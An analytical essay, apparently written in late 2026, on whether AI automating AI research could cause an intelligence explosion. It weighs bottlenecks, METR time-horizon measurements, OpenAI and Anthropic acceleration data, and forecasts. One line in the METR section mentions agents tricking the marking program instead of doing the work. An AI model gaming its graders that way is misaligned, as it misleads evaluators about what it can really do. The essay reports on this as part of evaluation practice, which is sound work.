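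Forethought looked for data shortages that would stop the loop and found two that would slow it. The first is that data gets harder to improve once it is better than anything people can produce, because AI systems must then make the improvements themselves, which takes a lot of compute. Forethought calls the second a "paradigm tax". Today's models understand the Transformer because people have written millions of tutorials, discussions and programs about it. When an AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist, and today's models learn poorly from a handful of examples. An AI could therefore fall behind human researchers on techniques it had just invented, even if it matched them on existing ones.

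Forethought argues that both problems slow every step but don't change whether each step is quicker than the last. Suppose three successive doublings of efficiency would take 6, 5 and 4.2 months. If data problems make each one 50 percent longer, they take 9, 7.5 and 6.3 months, and progress still accelerates. The argument is correct if the handicap stays the same, but if it grew from 50 to 100 to 150 percent, the doublings would take 9, 10 and 10.5 months, and progress would no longer accelerate. Forethought expects the handicap to shrink, because AI researchers would work on ways to learn from less data, and humans are proof that such learning is possible. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of an explosion.

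Its case is more optimistic about what happens afterwards. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the learning method behind AlphaZero mastered both, and the Transformer, which its inventors built for text, also works for images and sound. So a learning method that AI systems develop on digital tasks might well transfer to ordinary jobs. This is plausible, though it is a prediction about methods that don't exist yet. A lack of data could also matter much earlier, by delaying the automation of AI research. Companies have plenty of code to train on, but very few records of how a good scientist decides what to try next.

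### Time

Even with unlimited ideas, developers would still have to train the next model, and a training run for a leading model can take three months or more. Ord's generation time can't fall towards zero if every cycle includes a training run of fixed length.

The length of a training run isn't fixed, however. A company can use an improvement in efficiency to train a better model in the same time, or an equally good model in half the time. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) starts by assuming that software must double in efficiency about five times before the pace of progress doubles. To double the pace of the whole cycle, training must also take half as long, which uses up one more doubling. The requirement rises from five doublings to six, so acceleration takes about 20 percent longer. In a much more explosive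 scenario, where one doubling would have been enough, two are needed.

The delay is longer if full automation arrives suddenly, before companies have shortened their training runs. Forethought also modelled this case, assuming that software initially improves about ten times as fast as it does today. The table shows the time until the equations reach infinity.

| Doublings of efficiency needed to double the pace | No retraining | Retraining, first run lasts 30 days | Retraining, first run lasts 100 days |
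|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Training runs of about three months make an intelligence explosion in less than ten months unlikely, but they don't prevent one that takes a year or two. Companies can also improve a model without retraining it from scratch, through further training, better tools or cheaper ways to run it. The main weakness of Forethought's analysis is its assumption that training can always become shorter. If part of a run has to happen in sequence, extra efficiency won't remove it, and Forethought accepts that the delay could then be much longer. The same applies to experiments that can't begin until earlier ones have finished.

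### How much more efficient could software become?

Any feedback loop in software must eventually end, because every calculation needs some minimum amount of computing. Davidson and Houlden assumed in their simulations that, after full automation, software could become between a million and ten million billion times as efficient before it reached its effective limits. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so this range equals 6 to 16 years of AI progress at that pace.

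This range is a very wide assumption. Still, the tenfold speed-up that Chan and colleagues projected requires only a 360-fold gain in efficiency, or about 60,000-fold in the slower version with λ at 0.75. Both gains are below the lowest limit that Davidson and Houlden considered. If their range is even roughly right, physical limits would restrict how far an explosion goes but wouldn't prevent it from starting.

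### Which limits could stop an explosion?

Limited compute is the obstacle most likely to prevent a self-sustaining feedback loop. If useful experiments must be nearly as large as the latest model, or if most algorithmic gains need ever more chips, the loop is too weak to sustain itself, however much AI talent is available. It would also eventually be too weak if automation stalled before the last few tasks. Limited data and long training runs seem more likely to delay the loop by months or a few years than to stop it, provided that the disadvantage from limited data doesn't grow and training runs can be shortened.

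Progress could speed up for a while even under a firm compute limit. If σ is 0.71, as in manufacturing, a thousandfold increase in research labour would make progress about five times as fast at first. Several years of advances could arrive in one year before diminishing returns slowed progress. If σ is 0.5 or lower, however, even unlimited labour could at most double the pace, so any speed-up would be small.

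Experiments could narrow the range. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers different compute budgets at random. If those with a tenth of the chips found nearly as many improvements, compute would be a weak constraint. They would also test algorithms that do well in small training runs in large ones, to see whether small runs reliably predict the results of large ones. This bears directly on the disagreement between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates. Finally, they would vary algorithms and training data separately, because nobody knows how much "software progress" comes from better data. If most of it does, an explosion becomes somewhat less likely, though AI systems might also learn to filter and generate data themselves.

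Testing an idea at the largest scale takes as much compute as training a leading model, so only a few companies could do it. They could provide some of the missing evidence much more easily by publishing how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI systems that do research, as Cunningham and colleagues ask. Those figures would replace the one-third ratio that Whitfill and Wu had to apply to every company and every year.

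## How much of AI research can AI systems do today?

If people have to keep doing a fixed share of AI research, that share limits how much AI can speed up the research. So it matters which parts AI systems can already do, and how reliably. The evidence comes from outside researchers' tests and AI companies' records of their own work, which seem to disagree. The best public models can do some test tasks that take a skilled person more than a day, but according to the companies' records, agents stop being reliable on tasks that take a person about 15 minutes.

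### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known test comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A METR team, Kwa and colleagues (2025), proposed rating an AI system by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length means the time a skilled person needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with results that a computer can mark.
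2. It pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed.
3. It runs an AI agent six times on each task and looks for runs in which the agent tricked the marking program instead of doing the work.
4. It fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task, and reads off the length at which that chance is 50 percent.

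The result is the agent's 50 percent *time horizon*. The curve is a logistic one, which we can write as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time for a task, h is the 50 percent time horizon and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 16 hours and b is 1, the agent succeeds on half of 16-hour tasks, 80 percent of 4-hour tasks and 20 percent of 64-hour tasks.

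A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, based on how long they take people. It is often mistaken for how long an agent can work alone, but agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The chance of success also varies among tasks near an agent's horizon, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

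In March 2025, the longest time horizon was about an hour. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues) reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models, on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. It also reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Between 2019 and 2025, they doubled about every seven months.

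### Why long tasks are hard to measure

Testing better models requires longer tasks, and timing people on those is expensive. After METR (2026) enlarged its test in January, 31 of the 228 tasks were long enough to take a person eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the rest. The newest models failed so few tasks that their scores depended on a handful of results. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 5 hours 20 minutes, with an uncertainty range from under 3 hours to about 12. For its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, Lee (2026) reports a range of 5 to 66 hours in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours on this set of tasks were unreliable.

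The choice of tasks also affects the trend. The January changes shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, mostly because estimates for older models fell and those for newer ones rose. METR thinks the added tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the human completion times behind METR's estimates. METR treats the average time of the people who succeeded as exact, even when only a few people tried. Accounting for failed human attempts raises the time horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours could become 12 or 62. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The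 growth rate is therefore much better established than the time horizons themselves, although ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given its hardest tasks to stronger people, which would distort the growth rate too.

### What the companies record

According to Anthropic figures reported by Chan and colleagues, AI systems wrote over 80 percent of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. In August 2026, they completed 26 percent of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision, up from 1 percent in March.

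The second figure is more informative, because a company can hand over nearly all its coding and still depend on its programmers to decide what a program should do, explain it to an agent and check the result. The 26 percent counts work in which people mostly didn't intervene, but its meaning depends on how Anthropic defines "high-level supervision", and it doesn't show whether the work was routine or important.

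In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. However, Help Net Security reports that more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention.

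The follow-up in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, counts what agents complete on their own. Between March and October, their estimated success rate doubled from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours. On tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13 to 35 percent. The results depend heavily on the type of work:

| Task at OpenAI | Agents succeed on their own |
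|---|---|
| Monitoring a training run | 79% |
| Launching a training run | 35% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

The last row is surprising because programming is supposed to be what AI does best. One likely reason is that this code has to fit into a large existing system and run quickly on thousands of chips, so correct output is not enough. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives a similar spread of success rates for broader categories, with 69 percent for communication, 58 percent for analysis and 43 percent for building research infrastructure.

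OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily despite the failures. In October the average researcher ran the equivalent of 5.7 agent working days per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). At list prices, the median researcher's agents cost $2,400 a day. These figures measure effort, including effort spent on work that is discarded.

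### Minutes or hours?

The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, argues from such records that the benchmark charts are badly misleading about AI research. He finds that agents' success rate drops below 80 percent when tasks are longer than about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. OpenAI's own figure is slightly lower, and Naam raised it to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools.

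Estimates based on general benchmark scores are 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure and 41 times longer than the Google one. Naam adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80 percent figure grew much more slowly between June and October than expected from the benchmark trend. He blames a bias in the tests, since evaluators choose tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, and real work can seldom be marked that way.

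The argument depends a good deal on the 80 percent standard. METR's type of curve can turn OpenAI's published success rates into rough time horizons, if we treat the two groups of tasks as lasting three hours and six hours:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied task length at 50% success | 54 minutes | 2.4 hours |
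| Implied task length at 80% success | 13 minutes | 17 minutes |

The last figure is close to Naam's 16 minutes and hardly grew, but the 50 percent time horizon more than doubled in seven months, a rate of one doubling about every five months. On this reading, agents became much more likely to complete a long task but remained about as likely to fail a short one. Each column rests on only two data points, and the 80 percent lengths lie far outside the range of those points, so those estimates could be very inaccurate.

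At 50 percent success, METR's 27 hours is about eleven times OpenAI's 2.4 hours. Much of that gap could come from whose time each organisation counts. METR's contractors are new to a project, like a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who already knows the code and the earlier decisions would finish sooner, and Naam says they could be up to ten times faster. This can't explain the whole gap at 80 percent success. Naam is right that, at that threshold, office work exposes a lack of reliability that the benchmarks miss.

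Benchmark tasks are also graded differently from real work. An automatic test checks whether a program works, whereas colleagues also care whether they can read it, maintain it and fit it in with the rest of the code. In a March 2026 study described in METR's *Notes*, software project maintainers reviewed AI-written changes that had passed a benchmark's tests and would have rejected about half of them.

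Company records of how often agents succeed are biased because employees choose which tasks to give them. As agents improve, people may give them harder and vaguer tasks, which would hold down the success rate and hide some of the progress. People may also learn which tasks suit agents, which would raise the rate. OpenAI warns that such changes may explain part of the improvement in its records.

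Low reliability matters most when mistakes are hard to spot. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, an agent succeeds at it 46 percent of the time, and instructing the agent and checking its work takes half an hour. If the researcher must redo the whole task after a failure, the average time is 0.5 + 0.54 × 3, or about 2.1 hours, which saves nearly a third. If instructing and checking take an hour and a half, the average is 3.1 hours, slightly longer than doing the task without the agent. TechRadar reports that at OpenAI, agents' work can look finished but contain mistakes that take substantial effort to correct.

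METR had found something similar in a 2025 trial, in which experienced software developers took 19 percent longer when they used the AI tools of the time. People still cite this result, but it dates from when the best time horizon was about an hour. According to its *Progress Report* (2025), METR was already running a longer replication by that November. The original trial is still a useful warning that a model can do well on programming tests and yet slow down a good programmer.

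### Can agents make discoveries at a reasonable price?

Most research tasks have no fixed answer, so pass-or-fail scoring is a poor measure of performance on them. METR devised a measure called the *expenditure horizon*, which compares how much improvement people and AI agents achieve for the same money. Agents tend to find the easy gains cheaply and then get stuck, so they do better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which the two do equally well.

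METR estimated how much human labor goes into progress on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible on standard hardware. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 recorded steps. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and separately had an AI model estimate the effort behind each step. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each 1 percent gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR considers this figure very uncertain.

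Six models then tried to improve on a record from March 2026, each with up to $10,000 for computing and running costs. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 gained about 1 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5 percent. Estimated expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. At METR's price for human work, $10,000 would have bought a gain of about 4 percent.

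The contest is a hard test because volunteers had already spent almost two years finding the obvious improvements. It is also closer to real AI research than most benchmarks, because contestants have to think of an idea and test it, and the human contributors said that most of their time went into ideas that failed. The project's maintainer judged that the project could in principle use about 70 percent of the AI models' ideas, though many were not very original and few improved the record. Newer models have since replaced all six that were tested.

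Chan and colleagues cite a case in which AI systems, working on their own, solved a problem in AI safety research better than human experts did. Another automated system generated ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. Workshops have lower standards than the main conference, and one accepted paper isn't enough to tell how often such a system succeeds. However, GPT-6 still fails to solve some of OpenAI's own debugging problems, which experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

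### Where people still decide

METR's November tests included work that depends on judgment. In one test, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers scored the designs and found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot* (2026). In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The same models usually match or beat skilled people on METR's coding and optimisation tasks. Training explains much of the difference, because it works best on tasks that can be marked quickly, and nobody can quickly mark a choice of research direction.

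Designing a good test is an important part of AI research because the test determines what everyone tries to improve. It also affects the feedback loop, because if people have to decide what counts as progress, they have to keep up with what the agents produce.

OpenAI's records show a similar division of labour. OpenAI sorted its agents' activity into six phases, from choosing a research direction to communicating the findings. Agent use grew throughout the process between January and August 2026, but agents rarely did high-level planning. They write most of the code and can usually monitor a training run without help. People and agents share the work of designing experiments, building research systems and interpreting results, and people often correct the agents. People choose the goals, decide which results to believe and approve the expensive training runs. METR found a similar arrangement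 at Anthropic during an 11-week investigation. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that AI served mainly as a research assistant there, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

The origin of new ideas is harder to determine. OpenAI asked its researchers who had come up with the main ideas behind two recent models. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the researchers responsible for the main training run credited people with every idea and AI only with helping to carry them out. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another came up with the main idea alone, but it worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later training and safety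 monitoring credited people with every idea they named for both models.

These are recollections from a small group, and it is hard to assign credit for an idea that emerges in conversation, even between two people. Still, Chan and colleagues report that AI systems can in some situations predict better than human experts which research ideas will work, so this kind of judgment is possible for AI. Several OpenAI researchers complained that agents lack "research taste" and produce sloppy work that needs close review before anyone tries it at scale. One colleague had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

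## Is AI progress already accelerating, and is AI the cause?

In November 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had a year earlier, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. The evidence for the faster pace is better than the evidence that AI caused it. A company can also speed up because it spends more, hires more people or finds a better way to train models.

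### A common scale for AI models

No single benchmark can track progress over several years, because early models fail nearly all of its questions and later ones answer nearly all of them. Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to combine many benchmarks into one score. The index gives each model an ability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a steepness, s, so that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

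A program finds the values that best fit all the known results at once. Two models' scores can be compared even if the models were never given the same test, as long as results from other models link the tests.

If s is 0.2, a model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. Models 5, 10 and 15 index points better score 73, 88 and 95 percent, respectively. These steps are equal on the index, but the gain on the benchmark shrinks from 23 percentage points to 7.

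The size of an ECI point is a convention, so "twice as fast" only means twice as many points a year. But the scale isn't entirely arbitrary. Cunningham and colleagues report that the ECI has risen by a nearly constant amount, about 15 points, for every tenfold increase in training compute. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, and 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025.

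Progress on this scale had already sped up once. Epoch AI fitted several curves to data since 2023 and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of its four measures, including the ECI and METR's time horizons. The best fit used separate straight lines for ordinary models and for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump, followed by a trend two to three times as steep. Companies began training reasoning models before AI agents could do much research, so a large acceleration can happen without AI causing it. The three measures draw on similar kinds of tests, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

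### What METR found at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff studied Anthropic's internal records for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to the assessment's list, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, the material they saw included benchmark scores for unreleased models, the history of algorithmic efficiency, training compute, staff numbers, spending on AI agents, internal surveys and about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

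METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also considered evidence it could not publish, and judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

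METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster. If so, software progress must have sped up by a larger factor than total progress. For example, if compute and software had each contributed half of the earlier progress and compute's contribution stayed the same, software progress would have to triple for the total to double.

Diminishing returns make such a large change surprising. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected an acceleration of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. This makes it less likely that the investigators' expectations biased the result.

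METR also saw no sign that a shortage of ideas, data, or compute for training or experiments would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It is not confident about this, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. The finding also doesn't rule out a bottleneck that would let progress continue but stop it from getting any faster.

### What outsiders can check

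METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. METR's conclusions depended on the removed material, but METR remained free to publish them and to say that they did.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the cuts in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish wrote that publishing what was driving the speed-up would be commercially damaging and could show other companies how to go faster, but accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. The reason is serious, but readers still have to take much of the case on trust. That is harder because METR says its own researchers and Anthropic's are both very unsure how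 to fit the evidence together.

According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access to models and free use of them. Anthropic invited the investigation while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. A finding of rapid progress might have pleased investors, but it also drew attention to the danger of losing control of AI, and it came while Anthropic's chief executive was calling for the industry to slow down.

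The AECI chart is the main evidence that outsiders can examine. It looks much less dramatic without Anthropic's unreleased models, three of which finished training between July and October 2026. The technical report for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave an earlier estimate of 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer unreleased models.

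Much of the rise may also have come in one step. In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos, a class of models larger than its previous largest, Opus. A bigger model can produce a sudden jump in scores without any change in the pace of research. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the pseudonymous forum writer dprkay (2026) redrew the chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before also fits well, but that a jump alone does not. On this reading, Anthropic has still accelerated, but by less than METR's central estimate.

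### Catching up, and other reasons for a fast year

The 1.9 is the ratio of recent growth to earlier growth, so it depends on both rates. AECI has recently grown by about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. METR acknowledges that there may be reasons why Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 was unusually low. If the company's normal rate was 20 points a year, the acceleration falls from 1.9 to about 1.45.

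Anthropic may also have been catching up. A company behind its rivals can improve faster than the leader for a while by copying what has worked elsewhere. This could explain part of the change in late 2025, but it is less convincing for 2026, when Anthropic's models were among the best and there was less to copy. METR's time horizons, which track the best public models from any company, also began to double faster.

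AECI consists of tasks whose answers are easy to check, and companies can train models intensively on such tasks. Scores could therefore rise twice as fast while judgement, or usefulness in ordinary office work, improved at the old rate. METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks for this reason. It also says its estimate could be too low, because some growth rates had risen further in recent months and AECI has sometimes understated how quickly the practical effects of new models were growing.

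### OpenAI's record of prediction errors

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence* in November 2026. It tracks a different kind of measure, *pretraining loss*, which is how badly a model predicts the next fragment of a text it has not seen. OpenAI measured this on a fixed sample of its own computer code, before the training that teaches a model to reason and follow instructions.

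| Model | Loss (log-perplexity) | Typical probability given to the correct next fragment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began to produce major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |

The last column assumes natural logarithms, which are standard for this measure. The differences look small, but each came with abilities that nobody had predicted from the loss alone. Loss can't fall to zero because some text is impossible to predict. Pachocki expects small improvements to bring larger gains in ability as models approach the unknown minimum.

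In the METR analysis *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the pretraining loss of OpenAI's 13 models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A fall of 0.1 would take four and a half years at the earlier rate and less than eight months at the later one.

The sevenfold figure compares a burst of progress in pretraining with a period when pretraining had almost stalled, so it doesn't mean that OpenAI's models are improving seven times as fast. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. The models became far more capable in that time, mainly because of reasoning and other later training, which loss doesn't measure.

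That stall may explain the burst. gw (2026) notes in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once OpenAI had fixed its problems, it could apply all those ideas together and use the chips it had accumulated in the meantime. On this account, people did most of the work, and progress will slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

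OpenAI similarly attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation, though it says that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. OpenAI has little obvious reason to understate what its products can do, so its explanation counts against treating the curve as proof of a feedback loop.

The measurement may also be unreliable. OpenAI changed the way it splits text into fragments after GPT-4, which can alter the loss even if the model is no better, and the sample of code is small. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve may partly be an artefact. In an unusually direct comparison between companies, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on the same sample, splitting the text in the same way, and reported a loss of 0.819, close to that of the base model for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

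Anthropic's own loss curve, published on 4 December, also falls over time, but Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that loss leaves out the later reinforcement learning stage. Still, OpenAI's record helps answer one objection to the AECI result. Loss reflects a model's ability before it has practised on tasks with checkable answers, so that practice can't explain all of the recent acceleration.

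### How much of the speed-up is due to AI?

METR estimates that AI accounts for about 80 percent of Anthropic's current acceleration, but calls the figure very uncertain. If the company's pace has doubled from 1 to 2, it would be 1.2 without AI, so AI would be making the whole company about 1.7 times as fast.

The timing only partly fits this explanation. AECI began to rise faster in October 2025, but in March 2026 AI was still completing only 1 percent of Anthropic's research and development with just high-level supervision. New research also takes months to reach a finished model. METR therefore thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025 and AI's share grew later. AI could have contributed earlier by assisting people, which is still its main role at Anthropic, than by working alone.

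The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano offer a rival explanation: progress has sped up because spending and other inputs have grown. Steady growth in inputs wouldn't explain the speedup, since it had already produced the earlier, slower progress. Some input other than training compute, such as staff, data or chips for experiments, would have to be growing faster than before to explain a doubled pace. METR saw records of several of these inputs, but outsiders can't use them to test the explanation.

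The two explanations also overlap, because AI agents need chips. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to its own coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Any resulting acceleration could correctly be described as either a return on spending or AI doing research. If the acceleration depends on increasing spending on agents, it will slow when the budget stops growing.

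### Why twelvefold workers do not make a twelvefold company

Anthropic employees give much higher figures than METR does. In informal Slack polls in October, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express reports that this is double the figure they gave for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

| Measure of AI's effect | Date | Figure |
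|---|---|---|
| Technical workers' estimates in a METR survey | May 2026 | 1.4 to 2 times |
| Anthropic engineers' estimates for Mythos Preview | April 2026 | about 4 times |
| Code that each Anthropic contributor adds per day, compared with 2021–2024 | April to June 2026 | 8 times |
| Anthropic staff's estimates in Slack polls | October 2026 | about 12 times |
| Anthropic's overall pace, from all causes, as METR judges it | October 2026 | about 2 times |

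METR treats the Slack polls as very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into their answers. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. People are also poor judges of their own speed. In METR's 2025 trial, AI tools slowed programmers down, yet the programmers had expected to save 24 percent of their time and afterwards believed they had saved 20 percent (Language Log, *The effect of AI tools on coding*). Today's tools are far better, but nothing suggests that people have become better at estimating their own speed.

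Even if the figure of 12 is accurate, it describes the productivity of individual workers. Suppose Anthropic's researchers do get 12 times as much done while the supply of chips for experiments stays the same. If labour has a weight of one third in research, as in Ho and Whitfill's calculation, total research effort rises by a factor of 12^(1/3), or about 2.3. The estimates of 12 and 2 are therefore compatible. Some of the extra work may also have little value. If an engineer has an agent build ten charts that nobody would otherwise have made, this may count as days of labour saved, but it may not improve the next model.

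Counting code avoids the problem of self-reports but doesn't measure the code's quality. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that under each of several standard economic models, an eightfold increase in code implies that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's total output. This assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, which is a strong assumption when agents write most of it, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion. The calculation also covers only individual researchers, and the company as a whole would gain less.

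### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

AI could double the pace of research without starting an acceleration that sustains itself. As the growth equation showed, progress keeps accelerating on fixed inputs only if the feedback loops are strong enough. Cunningham and colleagues put this condition into terms that a company could measure:

1. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year while research effort has also roughly tripled. The returns to research effort, r, are therefore about 1.
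2. When efficiency rises 2.7-fold (one unit on a natural logarithmic scale), models gain about 6.5 ECI points.
3. To keep pace, those 6.5 points must also raise research effort 2.7-fold. That works out at roughly 15 percent per point.

Anthropic would be at the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15 percent more productive. To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues combined the 16-point rise since February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any benefit from AI, with the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's engineers reported in April 2026. This works out to a compounded gain of about 9 percent per point, or about 0.6 of the strength needed to reach the threshold.

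Both numbers could easily be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If so, with research effort unchanged, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7 percent, so the loop would already be strong enough. But they think the engineers' fourfold figure is very likely too high, and it measures only people's work, which is just one input to research.

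If we correct for this by giving labour a weight of one third, a fourfold gain in engineers' productivity raises research effort only 1.6-fold, or 3 percent per point, which is about a fifth of what is needed. If engineers were really only twice as productive, the increase would be less than a tenth of what is needed. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger, which is about the range these corrections give. Most of the gap between his pessimism and the 9 percent estimate therefore disappears if we stop treating engineers' reports of their own productivity as a measure of research.

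A loop below the threshold still speeds up progress. At 0.6 of the required strength, each improvement leads to a further 0.6 of an improvement, then 0.36, and so on, so the total approaches 1 / (1 − 0.6), or 2.5 times the original gain. At a fifth of the required strength the total is 1.25 times the original gain, and at a tenth it is 1.11. If METR is right that AI has made Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast, the loop would be at about 0.4 of the required strength, between Naam's estimate and that of Cunningham and colleagues. This is only a rough comparison, since the gains take time to accumulate and METR's figure covers all progress, including progress from added compute.

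Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per AECI point to rise, because going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The staff reports don't yet show such a rise. Anthropic employees' estimates tripled from about 4 in April to about 12 in October. At its recent rate, AECI would have risen about 14 points over that period. The estimates therefore grew by about 8 percent per point, much the same as before, although the polls and the earlier survey may not be comparable. To test for acceleration directly, a company would have to hold its staff and chips constant and see whether each new model still arrived sooner than the last.

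## What dates do forecasters give now, and how do they reach them?

Several prominent forecasters now expect AI to take over AI research in 2027 or 2028, and some brought their dates forward in November 2026 because of METR's assessment of Anthropic. The earliest detailed forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the group's latest dates.

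Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published his forecast in *Automating AI Research* (2026). Paul Christiano, who runs the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave his to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in the interview *Paul Christiano* (2026). Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave his in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a discussion with Kokotajlo that Patel recorded. In the table, a median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened.

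| Forecaster | Made in | Event | Date and probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Authors' medians run from May to November 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35 to 65% before 2028 |
| Paul Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence | About 1 in 3 within a year |
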